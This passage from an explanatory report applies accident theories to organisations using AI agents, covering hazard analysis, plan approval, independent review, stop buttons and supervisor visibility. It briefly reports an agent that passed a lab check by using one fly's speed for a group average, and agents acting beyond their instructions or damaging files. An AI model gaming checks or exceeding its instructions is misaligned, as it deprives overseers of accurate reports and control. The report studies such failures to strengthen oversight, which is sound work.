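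Backups also had mixed results. On 24 November 1961, all the lines linking the headquarters of the US bomber force to the air defence command and the missile warning stations went dead at once. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* explains that the lines all ran through one relay station but were supposed to be independent, so the commanders had to consider an enemy attack. Bomber crews started their engines. Headquarters then reached a B-52 flying near the warning station at Thule, in Greenland, and its crew confirmed by radio that there was no attack.

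In January 1968, another B-52 carrying nuclear weapons crashed about seven miles from the Thule station. The ordinary explosives in its bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion might have cut off contact with the station and led the United States to conclude that it was under attack. A 1959 study by Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, had warned that an accident could look like the start of a war, according to the National Security Archive. The flights near Thule, which had helped to settle one false alarm, might therefore have caused a much worse one. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* notes that the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air the day after the crash.

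Sagan found high reliability theory the weaker of the two. The blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes his conclusion that the military had less success than people thought, but "more success than we should have reasonably expected". He attributes the problems to the inherent limits of organisational safety, not incompetence.

Leveson and colleagues observe that the same near misses could show either how lucky the country was or how well its defences worked. The absence of an accidental nuclear explosion does little to settle the matter. If the risk had been a constant 1% a year, the chance of 60 years without an explosion would be about 55% (0.99⁶⁰). At 0.1% a year, it would be about 94%. The record is therefore good evidence against a very high annual risk, but weak evidence about whether the risk was worrying or small.

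### How errors go unnoticed for years

The closed valves, the bad wiring and the shared relay station all existed before anyone needed the systems to work. Three other researchers tried to explain how such problems persist.

In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the sociologist Barry Turner described an incubation period before a disaster, when events that contradict people's beliefs about a danger accumulate but nobody notices or understands them. Often each organisation has part of the information. One of Turner's cases was the 1968 collision at Hixon, England, between an express train and a road transporter carrying a 120-ton transformer. The automatic barriers at the level crossing gave about 24 seconds' warning, which was enough for ordinary traffic, but the transporter needed about a minute to cross. The railway knew the timing, and the haulage company knew how slow its vehicle was. A driver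 could have phoned the signalman before crossing, but nobody did.

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), the psychologist James Reason separates active failures from latent ones. An active failure has an immediate effect and usually comes from someone doing the work, such as a pilot or a train driver. A latent failure is an earlier decision, often by a designer or manager, that causes harm only when something else triggers it. A latent specification error is one kind of latent failure. Reason compares latent failures to germs that a body can carry for years before it falls ill. He argues that nobody can foresee every trigger, but that people can look for the latent failures.

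Reason supports this with an industry analysis of 180 events at nuclear plants, which had 387 root causes. Human performance problems made up 52% of the causes. Of these problems, 43% were deficient procedures or documentation and 16% were failures to follow procedures, or about 22% and 8% of all root causes. The data are from 1983 and 1984, and investigators may find it easy to call a procedure deficient in hindsight. Even so, training staff to follow instructions more strictly would not, alone, have fixed the larger problem of deficient procedures.

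Reason admits that his comparison with germs is "far from being a workable theory". He writes that it would be of little use if people could identify latent failures only after an accident. He calls for general indicators of poor health in an organisation, comparable to a blood pressure reading, and for evidence that they predict accidents.

Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) explains how everyday practice can hide a problem. In 1994, two American fighter planes shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The weather was clear and the helicopters were following an announced flight plan. Written orders required fighters to check the area before any other aircraft entered, but over time helicopter crews had started flying in first. Snook calls this gradual departure from written rules "practical drift". Each group's habits made sense for its own work, and for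 years they caused no trouble. But the fighter pilots still assumed that no friendly aircraft would be there before them.

Drift can undermine a good rule, but it can also hide a bad one, as when a clerk quietly skips the phone customers. People can also keep following a rule after its purpose has disappeared. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on high reliability, describes an inspector who watched a gun drill and asked about a step that no one could explain. A First World War veteran recognised that the man was holding the horses, which were no longer there. The book's source is a folklorist, so the story may be a legend, but the book acknowledges that highly reliable organisations probably have obsolete steps too.

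### The systems criticism

Leveson and colleagues argue that both theories wrongly assume that accidents begin when a component fails. Perrow defines an accident as a failure that damages part of a system. High reliability theorists tend to assume that a system will be safe if every person and part performs reliably. Neither view accounts well for the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software followed its specification and shut down the engines too early.

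The mistake matters most for redundancy. On an aircraft carrier, a second person checking a setting can catch the first person's slip because such slips are largely random. These checks do not correct a design error, because everyone is working from the same design. Leveson and colleagues conclude that the two sides were arguing about different systems. Perrow was thinking of design errors in complex systems, while the carrier researchers were thinking of individual slips in simpler ones.

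Dulac and colleagues also doubt that the organisations in the carrier studies faced Perrow's problem. Air traffic control is loosely coupled by design, because controllers divide the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft far apart, which gives them time to correct mistakes. A carrier in peacetime can delay its flights in bad weather. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, two of the high reliability researchers, wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Dulac and colleagues argue that an organisation with such knowledge is not interactively complex, so its safety supports Perrow's theory.

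The space shuttle, by contrast, had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, and at any time NASA had over 3,000 waivers allowing it to fly with problems that engineers had not fully resolved. NASA could not have waited to fly until it understood everything. Most companies that compete by introducing new technology are in a similar position, though usually with less at stake.

Another problem is that the researchers chose organisations with good records and then described their habits, but unsafe organisations might have the same habits. Perrow similarly complains that accident investigators blame the conditions they find after an accident without examining plants that had the same conditions and no accident.

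### Replies to the criticism

Rochlin and colleagues, who studied the carriers, describe less complete knowledge than "nearly full knowledge" suggests. They write that nobody, on or off the ship, can know every task needed to fly the aircraft safely. When the Navy introduced jets and angled flight decks, crews had no books on how to fit them into existing routines and learned at sea. Leveson and colleagues reply that carriers have had only a few major changes in nearly 75 years. Both descriptions can be true, because the people on a carrier change quickly while its technology changes slowly. The studies are therefore good evidence that an organisation can stay reliable with new staff, but weaker evidence that it can do so with new technology.

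Schulman (2021), another member of the Berkeley project, argues that uncertainty does not rule out reliable management in these organisations, because people can use errors to study what they do not know. He accepts that this may not hold elsewhere and gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of uncertainty so great that "reliability" may be the wrong standard.

Perrow's theory also survives some of the criticism. Leveson and colleagues object that he rates mining and manufacturing as fairly simple, although mining is dangerous and chemical plants have many accidents. But he lists chemical plants among his complex and tightly coupled systems, and he expects mines to have plenty of ordinary, preventable accidents. A fair test would count only system accidents, which is difficult because investigators have to judge what people could have foreseen. Perrow admits that he may have rated some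 industries partly by how often they had accidents, which would make his argument circular. He cites a study of petrochemical plants by Wolf and Berniker (1999) that measured complexity and coupling more directly and supported his theory.

Leveson and colleagues recommend treating safety as a problem of control. Engineers first decide what must never happen, such as two aircraft coming too close together. They then check whether every part of the organisation, from regulators to software, has the instructions and information to prevent it. In particular, they look for places where someone could be mistaken about the system's state, as the operators were at Three Mile Island.

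The approach is designed to find errors in specifications, but the evidence for it is limited. In a computer model of NASA's plans for new space missions, attempts to speed up development improved the schedule by less than 2% and made the design much less safe. This shows that the method can produce useful and unexpected advice, but not that organisations using it have fewer accidents than others.

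### What each theory predicts for a wrong instruction

None of these writers puts the question quite this way, but their arguments have fairly clear implications for errors in the specification itself.

| Account | People should find the error in time if ... | They will probably miss it if ... |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accident theory | it causes harm by itself, slowly enough for them to trace the cause | it matters only in combination with other conditions, and the harm spreads quickly |
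| High reliability theory | those close to the work know what a good result looks like and can stop | everyone shares the mistaken assumption, or nobody sees the results |
| Turner, Reason and Snook | someone examines old rules and compares them with actual practice | warning signs are scattered, or informal practice makes up for the rule |
| Systems approach | engineers decide which outcomes to prevent and check the specification against them | they never think of the harmful outcome |

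The wrong closures caused by the activity field would probably not count as a system accident. One wrong definition led directly to them, and anyone who compared it with the phone records could have seen why. Perrow's theory does not make that harm inevitable. The errors themselves are better described as inevitable. Reason writes that even the best-run organisations make a significant number of influential decisions that turn out to be wrong, so they need to detect these mistakes and recover from them.

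The year 2000 computer problem is the largest example of a shared specification error that people found in time. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many programs would have read 2000 as 1900. In a postscript to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow treated the problem as the "quintessential" normal accident of the age. Many systems failed on 1 January 2000, but the failures stayed isolated. He later attributed this to extensive repairs and testing, and also concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

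Organisations had unusual advantages in that search that the company with the activity field lacked. They knew what the error was, roughly where to look, and the exact date it would start to matter.

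## Does either theory fit organisations that use AI agents?

Perrow placed whole industries on his chart. That works poorly for AI agents, because even one company may have days or only seconds to correct the same agent's mistakes, depending on how it runs the agent. Normal accident theory therefore fits some of these arrangements well and others hardly at all. High reliability theory draws on organisations that knew their technology well and kept it for decades, whereas companies may replace an agent's model within months.

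### One agent, two deployments

The company in the account-closing example could set up its agent in either of these ways.

| Design feature | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The agent has its own, which can only suspend accounts. | The agent shares one with a billing agent and a records agent. |
| Chained agents | No other agent acts on a suspension. | Each closure prompts the billing agent to refund the balance and the records agent to erase the customer's file. |
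| Reversibility | Staff can restore an account for 90 days. | Nobody can recover an erased file. |
| Time to intervene | The agent suspends 200 accounts a night. | The agent closes 8,000 accounts in an hour. |

If complaints stop the work after five nights, the first agent will have suspended 1,000 accounts, about 200 of them wrongly, and staff can restore them all. The second will have closed all 8,000, and the company will have lost the files of 1,600 active customers.

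Reversibility and time affect coupling, because they determine how much slack people have. Shared credentials and chained agents add complexity. The records agent would erase the phone records along with everything else, and the company would have no way to find out which customers it had wronged. Someone who reviewed the three agents separately might not foresee this, since each does its own job correctly. The shared credential makes the trouble harder to trace, because all three agents appear in the log under the same identity, and harder to stop, because cancelling the credential would halt all three.

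*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) proposes scoring such differences before an accident. For each thing an AI system controls, an assessor rates coupling and complexity from 1 to 5. The assessor also estimates how soon an output takes effect, how visible the system's state is, how often people check it, and how easily they could correct a fault. Williams and Yampolskiy admit that judging complexity is subjective, because a process that baffles a novice can look simple to an experienced operator. The scheme is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a measurement.

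Companies can also create tight coupling without meaning to, as PocketOS did when it left an overly powerful token within its agent's reach.

### When automated systems act on one another

Perrow's theory is most relevant where several automated systems respond to one another. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell nearly 10% in minutes. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) summarises the SEC's explanation. A program sold a large holding within 20 minutes, which would normally have taken several hours. Its users could have told it to take price and time into account, but they had not. Other firms' high-speed trading programs reacted to the sale, and prices fell rapidly.

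If that explanation is right, a flawed instruction caused a system accident. The selling program followed its settings, and its users could not see how their competitors' programs would respond. But other researchers dispute the SEC's account, and prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market, so it is uncertain how much the selling program contributed.

Aviation provides more evidence. The safety researcher David Woods, in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (2025), cites a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents, which found that connections between automated systems can spread failures that would otherwise stay isolated, and that one system can hide another's errors. Complexity can also hide links that turn supposed backups into a single point of failure. Woods warns that literal-minded agents will do the "right" thing for a world they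 are not in, which describes the account closures well. The aviation findings are based on data, but applying them to AI agents is an analogy.

Researchers have more direct evidence about groups of language-model agents. *The CASE Framework* (2026) cites experiments in which 24 to 200 agents played repeated coordination games. The groups developed shared conventions and collective biases that no individual agent had. Testing agents one at a time can therefore miss how they behave together, but results from games may not explain accidents in companies.

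*EAIR* (2026), a study of groups of agents inside companies, includes normal accidents among the older ideas that anticipated several of its risk categories. It also cites research in which even strong models could not reliably identify which agent or step had caused a failure. The operators at Three Mile Island had a similar difficulty, and a company that relies on one AI system to diagnose another may too.

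Other claims go further than the evidence. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) hypothesises that even perfectly aligned agents can fail as a group "when feedback, topology, and collective incentives dominate behavior". This is almost true by definition, because the quoted condition is that something other than the individual agents controls the outcome. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses "strong coupling" for agents so close and so similar that bad behaviour spreads faster between them. Perrow's tight coupling concerns time and slack, so the terms are not interchangeable. Ten copies of the account-closing agent would make the same mistake even if they worked slowly and never communicated.

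### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air defence systems that can both identify a threat and fire at it without a human command. Scharre, a former fellow at a Washington defence think tank, uses them to show how much depends on the organisation in charge.

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer classified it as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft's identification equipment did not reply to the battery's signal, probably because of a power failure. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen.

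On 2 April, a battery falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery from standby to "ready" to prepare for an engagement. But it was in automatic mode, so it fired at once, and its missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Investigators could not establish why the missile hit that aircraft.

Scharre considers both shootdowns normal accidents. The second fits well, because it combined a false signal, a setting that the operator had forgotten or did not know about, and an aircraft that happened to be nearby. The first is more doubtful, because the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the identification system had performed poorly in many earlier training exercises. Perrow classed disasters that followed from large, known mistakes as avoidable, and the first shootdown seems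 closer to that group, since the armed forces had seen the fault repeatedly and not fixed it.

In 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) cites Scharre's book *Army of None*, which describes how the Navy then adopted many practices of high reliability organisations on its Aegis cruisers. Scharre suggests that only a high reliability organisation can safely use an autonomous weapon.

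Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, make their own comparison of the two services and give more detail.

| | Army: Patriot | Navy: Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Automated authority | The system can fire at threats that meet set criteria unless someone stops it. | The same |
| Usual practice | Official guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default. | Training and doctrine favour human decisions. |
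| Identifying a contact | Operators tended to accept the system's answer. | Several trained sailors take part and can do the work manually. |
| Training | Crews practised rote drills and learned to trust the system. | A 1991 manual warned that the identification equipment might be faulty. |

The official reviews support much of what Scharre and Kahn and colleagues write about Patriot. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating method was largely automatic, that operators had learned to trust the software, and that this suited heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, Patriot crews engaged nine enemy missiles in a month when coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. The board recommended giving operators more control. It also blamed the identification system and poor information sharing, and noted that investigators often lacked the data to determine exact causes. Its public summary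 mentions Aegis only as part of an air defence network that shared too little information, so it offers no support for the Navy half of the comparison.

### A flawed specification in the Tornado case

The British inquiry also found fault with the criteria the Army had given the system for recognising anti-radiation missiles. They were "very broad" because they covered many types of missile from around the world. The inquiry concluded that they should have been much narrower, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met the criteria as it began its descent.

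The crew also did what their instructions allowed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Narrower criteria might have saved the aircraft, so the case at least partly passes the correction test, though working identification equipment would also have saved it.

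A person approved this shot, but the approval added little protection. The crew saw a missile symbol, which the computer had assigned using the broad criteria. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a limited view of other aircraft in the area. Scharre told the news site Breaking Defense that an inattentive or complacent operator provides only "the illusion of human judgment". The Tornado case suggests that even an attentive operator may not provide much more without a second source of information or time to use it. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

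### How much does the comparison prove?

Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes as evidence that an organisation that favours human decisions can also fail. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, while fighting Iranian ships, reported a military aircraft descending. This is good evidence that people under stress can misread a correct display. It is weaker evidence against Scharre's argument, because the Navy made its reforms after the disaster, and the training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from three years after it.

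A fairer test would examine how Aegis crews have performed since the reforms. Even an accident-free record would mean little unless they had met as many friendly aircraft as the Patriot crews, with as little time to decide. The comparison shows that two organisations can supervise similar automation very differently, but not how much of any difference in accidents came from the supervision.

*Machine Failing*, a 2024 study of military accidents, offers a rival explanation. It argues that both theories neglect how armed forces acquire software. They often leave development to contractors and give the system's future users little say, so the causes of an accident may go back decades. The study applies this argument to the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns. The argument fits the Tornado case, because the crew could not have narrowed the criteria in the minute they had. Many companies that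 use AI agents are in a similar position, since another firm built the model and the staff who supervise it had no part in its design.

### Do the conditions for high reliability hold?

High reliability theorists described organisations whose members knew almost everything technical about their work. No company knows that much about a large language model, but finding a flawed instruction often takes a different kind of knowledge. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model for allocating extra care to high-risk patients. The model used the cost of a patient's past care to measure how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on healthcare than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but overlooked what the cost figures left out. Somebody who understood healthcare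 spending could have spotted the error without knowing how the model worked, just as a phone operator could have spotted the bad activity field.

Stable processes are harder to achieve. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a new model version can fundamentally change how a group of agents behaves, and advises testing every updated agent again. Aircraft carriers replace their crews gradually, at an average of about 2.5% a month, so the sailors who remain can teach the newcomers. A company that changes models replaces every copy of its agent at once. If the old model tended to ask about doubtful instructions and the new one doesn't, the company may lose a safeguard it didn't know about.

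Companies have one advantage over the Navy. They can run a new model on thousands of past cases before they put it to work, which nobody can do with a recruit. This test would reveal many changes in behaviour, but not a flawed instruction that the old and new models both follow.

Training is a problem for the people as well as the agents. A carrier crew learns by doing the work, whereas staff who only supervise an agent get less practice at the job they may have to take over. Kroll and colleagues write that people generally make poor backups for automation, because they become complacent and lose track of the situation when they are not in active control. Someone who has closed accounts by hand may know about the phone customers, but her successor may have seen only the agent's reports.

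The last condition is that everyone treats safety as a priority. On a carrier, a sailor can stop flights without fear of punishment. Companies often adopt agents to save time, and an employee who halts one loses some of that time. Kroll and colleagues describe technology companies that prize speed and novelty and give safety reviewers no power to stop a release. They argue that letting people raise concerns is not enough unless the organisation has already agreed to act on them. Their evidence comes from past disasters and selected examples, so it shows how commercial pressure can override a safety rule but not how common this is among companies that use agents.

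### Can agents take over the habits of reliable organisations?

Dietterich, a computer scientist, wants people and AI systems together to form high reliability organisations. He proposes that AI systems watch for near misses and for signs of overconfidence or complacency in the human team, and have the power to halt operations. He also argues that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot become highly reliable.

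His example is face recognition. Police in South Wales used it at 15 public events and caught 234 people wanted on warrants, but they also had 2,451 false alarms, or 91.3% of all alarms. Dietterich thinks a police force could manage this if staff checked every alarm. But an officer would have no time to check an alarm from her body camera while confronting someone she believed to be armed. Dietterich reached this conclusion about the two settings by reasoning, not from the false alarm data. It brings him close to Perrow, because he treats some uses as too fast for good organisation to make safe.

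Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, propose building the five habits of reliable organisations into the agents themselves. For coding agents, preoccupation with failure becomes a reward for code that runs successfully from start to finish. Reluctance to simplify becomes a requirement to run code before accepting it, and sensitivity to operations becomes a review of the code's critical parts by several agents. The proposals are based on an analogy with human organisations, which Xian and colleagues acknowledge is imperfect, partly because language-model agents do not keep consistently to their assigned roles.

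The proposed checks would probably catch many programming slips. They would be less effective against a flawed instruction, because code that closes the wrong accounts can run without errors. Several agents that checked the closures against the activity field would agree with one another because they would all be relying on the same misleading data.

A company could also tell one agent to act as a critic. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments with human teams in which assigned devil's advocates had limited effect when their dissent was not genuine or their colleagues saw it as a formality. They warn that an organisation cannot install a safety culture the way it installs an operating system. Experiments would be needed to show whether people would take an AI critic more seriously than a human one.

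### Automation after years of drift

The two theories may describe different periods in the life of one organisation. Williams and Yampolskiy take this idea from Shrivastava and colleagues, who tried to reconcile the theories. At first, people follow well-designed procedures and the organisation is highly reliable. Everyday practice then drifts away from the written rules, usually without harm. If an emergency or a special operation suddenly requires everyone to work closely together again, they are unprepared, and a normal accident can follow.

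Giving a job to an AI agent can produce the same sudden change. If the company's clerks have quietly skipped phone customers for years, the written rule first takes full effect within an hour of an agent getting the job.

This extension to AI agents is an analogy too, but researchers could test it. If it is right, new agents should cause the most unexpected harm in jobs where employees' past decisions differed most from the written rules.

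## Which organisational designs catch a flawed instruction before it spreads?

A company seldom knows how far its clerks' decisions have drifted from the written rule, so it needs other ways to find out whether the rule is safe to automate. Before the agent starts, the company can analyse the hazards of the instruction, ask someone to approve the agent's plan, or have an independent reviewer check it. While the agent works, the company can let staff stop it, release the work in small reversible steps, and collect reports of near misses. Researchers have measured plan approval and review in AI systems, but the case for the other designs rests mostly on reasoning and on experience in other industries.

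### Hazard analysis

The systems approach to accidents comes with a practical method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed. Analysts look for commands that could cause harm even if every part of the system works. *RL-STPA* (2026) divides the method into five steps, which the account-closing company could follow like this:

1. Decide which losses to prevent. The company doesn't want to lose customers who still deal with it, so the hazard is a closed account that belongs to an active customer.
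2. Draw a diagram of who controls what. The manager instructs the agent, the agent closes accounts, and the agent learns from the database which customers are active. The phone staff know this too, but nothing in the diagram carries their knowledge to the agent.
3. List the commands that could be unsafe.
4. Work out why the agent might give each of them.
5. Write rules that prevent them.

For the list of commands, Leveson, in *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements*, gives four ways in which a command can be unsafe.

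| Type of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| A necessary command is missing. | The agent does not warn a customer before closing her account. |
| The command itself causes harm. | The agent closes the account of a customer who phones every month. |
| The command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order. | The agent erases a customer's file before she has had time to object. |
| The command stops too soon or continues too long. | The agent goes on closing accounts after complaints have begun. |

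The fourth step is the most likely to expose the bad definition. Analysts ask how the agent could treat an active customer as inactive. The agent sees only the activity field, so they have to find out what the field records and how else customers reach the company. Leveson similarly asks how software that opens a chemical reactor's catalyst and cooling-water valves could treat the water valve as open when it is closed. Her analysis produces the rule that the water valve must be fully open before the catalyst valve opens. The company's rule would be that the agent must check log-ins, calls and letters before it closes an account.

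STPA can find wrong rules and missing cases. It can also find excessive permissions, because analysts consider every command the agent can give. Leveson's list of possible causes also includes conflicting commands and changes over time. STPA will still miss an outdated premise unless someone repeats the analysis after circumstances change.

Leveson reports that STPA found more routes to accidents than older methods in every comparison, and at a lower cost. But she developed the method, gives no figures, and does not show that finding more routes led to fewer accidents. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that researchers have only recently started to apply STPA to the most advanced AI systems. STPA also takes a lot of work, so a company could not use it for every instruction. It is better suited to a standing policy that an agent will apply thousands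 of times than to a single request.

The method fails if the analysts share the mistake. If they define the hazard as closing the account of someone who has logged in recently, the analysis will confirm the bad rule. In *Safety-III*, Leveson leaves stakeholders to decide which losses are unacceptable, which is a good reason to include someone who takes customers' calls.

A company might save work by having a language model do the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to such a tool and found that the tool also created hazards, such as sending out a report with unresolved errors.

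### Plan approval

People seem to read an agent's plans more carefully than its requests to take single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approved 97% of single actions but rejected 39% of plans. This gap is weak evidence that users find errors, though. A user may reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach, and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all single actions, because most are harmless.

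An experiment gives better evidence about whether people catch a single dangerous action. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, which replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

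The testers had little reason to be careful, since they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for an automatic check that replaces such requests. Even so, other evidence supports the finding that attention fades. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without making its effects clear. (A few cases involved both.)

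Fatigue is only part of the reason people approve an agent's actions automatically. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved their attention from individual requests to the work as a whole.

People should concentrate better when they are asked for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that some products ask users to approve a plan instead of each step. It also reports that Anthropic cut approval requests by 84% by letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little damage.

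Whether the manager spots the bad definition depends on how the agent words its plan. "Close all accounts with no activity for 12 months" only repeats her instruction. She would learn more if the agent wrote "I will close 8,000 accounts, counting only website log-ins as activity" and listed ten of the customers. About two of the ten would be phone customers, and she might recognise a name. An agent can write such a plan without suspecting anything, so this safeguard does not depend on the agent deciding to ask a question.

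A plan can also reveal a mistyped refund limit or two instructions that conflict. It is less useful when the manager believes the wrong rule is correct, because the plan will match what she expects. None of these measurements covers that situation. Anthropic's testers missed commands that were plainly dangerous, and a plausible company policy gives a reviewer even less reason to object.

### Independent review

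A second reviewer adds protection only if they can catch mistakes the first one missed. Redundant checks have long had this problem, and using a second AI model solves only part of it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. More accurate models matched more often, even when different companies had built them.

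Taking a majority vote among models can give worse results than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others often outvoted it.

A company could instead investigate whenever any reviewer objects, but this would cause false alarms. If each of 15 reviewers independently objected to 5% of sound instructions, about 54% of sound instructions would receive at least one objection (1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54).

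Programming experiments come closer than agreement on wrong answers to showing how often two models will miss the same flaw. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used coding agents to repeat a well-known 1986 experiment in which programmers working separately from the same specification made many of the same mistakes. The researchers ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million test inputs and found 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the errors had been independent.

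Many of the programs contained the same geometry mistake. They calculated the circle that passes through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Some other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification. Voting still helped. On average, groups of three programs failed 131 times, compared with 387 times for single programs.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit with twelve models and 224 problems. Voting among three programs gave 43% of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, and only 27% when the same model had written all three. The programs' failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted value. This is discouraging for catching cases that a rule omits, since those also tend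 to be ones its author did not have in mind.

In both experiments, researchers scored the programs against answers they took to be correct. If the specification is wrong, every program that follows it will be wrong in the same way, and the vote will be unanimous.

Reviewers also have difficulty noticing what is absent. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Single reviews by four models found only 14% to 21% of the errors in which a function was missing. Across all the errors, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. The difference may reflect GPT-5.4's ability more than its independence, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair. These figures are rough, since Song could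 not check the Claude reviews against the model's original output.

When an instruction is flawed, what the reviewer knows probably matters more than which model it is. A different model with the same log-in data would approve the account closures, but a second copy of the same model could find all 1,600 errors if it had the phone records and a reason to search them. The same applies to human reviewers. After the Kiro outage, Amazon required peer review of changes to its live systems, which will help most when the second engineer knows something the first does not.

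### Authority to stop

A sailor on an aircraft carrier can call off a landing but cannot order one. Leveson and colleagues explain that the conditions for calling one off are simple, so he doesn't need to know about the wider system.

The account-closing company could give all its phone operators similar authority. An operator who heard from a customer with a closed account could halt the agent, but only the manager could restart it or change the rule. If the operator was wrong, some inactive accounts would stay open for another day.

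This works because leaving an account open is safe. But an agent moving customer records between two databases may leave some in neither if somebody stops it halfway. STPA can reveal this problem, since one of its four types of unsafe command is one that stops too soon. The company would then have to redesign the transfer before giving anyone a stop button. Leveson and colleagues recommend the same order for busy airports, where they would first change the procedures or runways so that a pilot can safely abandon a landing.

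Anthropic's automatic check can likewise block an agent's action but cannot order the agent to do anything. After a block, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the paid testers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in tests, an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of the 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions.

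The check would probably let the account closures through, because it judges an action largely by whether the user authorised it. In Anthropic's study of real sessions, among those its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This comparison leaves out harm from flawed instructions, because the user explicitly requested it.

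Stopping the agent can catch any kind of flaw, but only after the flaw has produced something a person recognises as wrong, and only if the person acts in time. An operator who hears the first complaint after five days cannot save any accounts from an agent that finished within an hour.

### What a supervisor can see

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, argues that a pause button doesn't help people who can't tell when to press it. Supervisors also need to understand what the agent can do, see enough of its work, and have real control over it. Companies that sell agents often provide the button and neglect the rest, since a confirmation request is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

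A complete record of agents' messages may be too long to use. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to answer a trivia question: of the US cities where presidents were born, which two are farthest apart from west to east? The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. A supervisor reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to read them.

Checking only the final result can also mislead. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine research tasks. One agent had to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. It passed because its answer was within the permitted margin. The scientists then examined its method and found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at about the average speed. The account-closing agent has the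 opposite problem. It follows the rule perfectly but produces wrong results, so checking whether it followed the rule would not reveal the error.

The project's lead researcher had a better check for another task, tracking the flies' legs. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so he plotted the movement of both and looked for lines that rose and fell in turn. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The plot took seconds to read and relied on a fact about flies, not on the agent's account of its work. It could still miss an error that shifted every label by one video frame.

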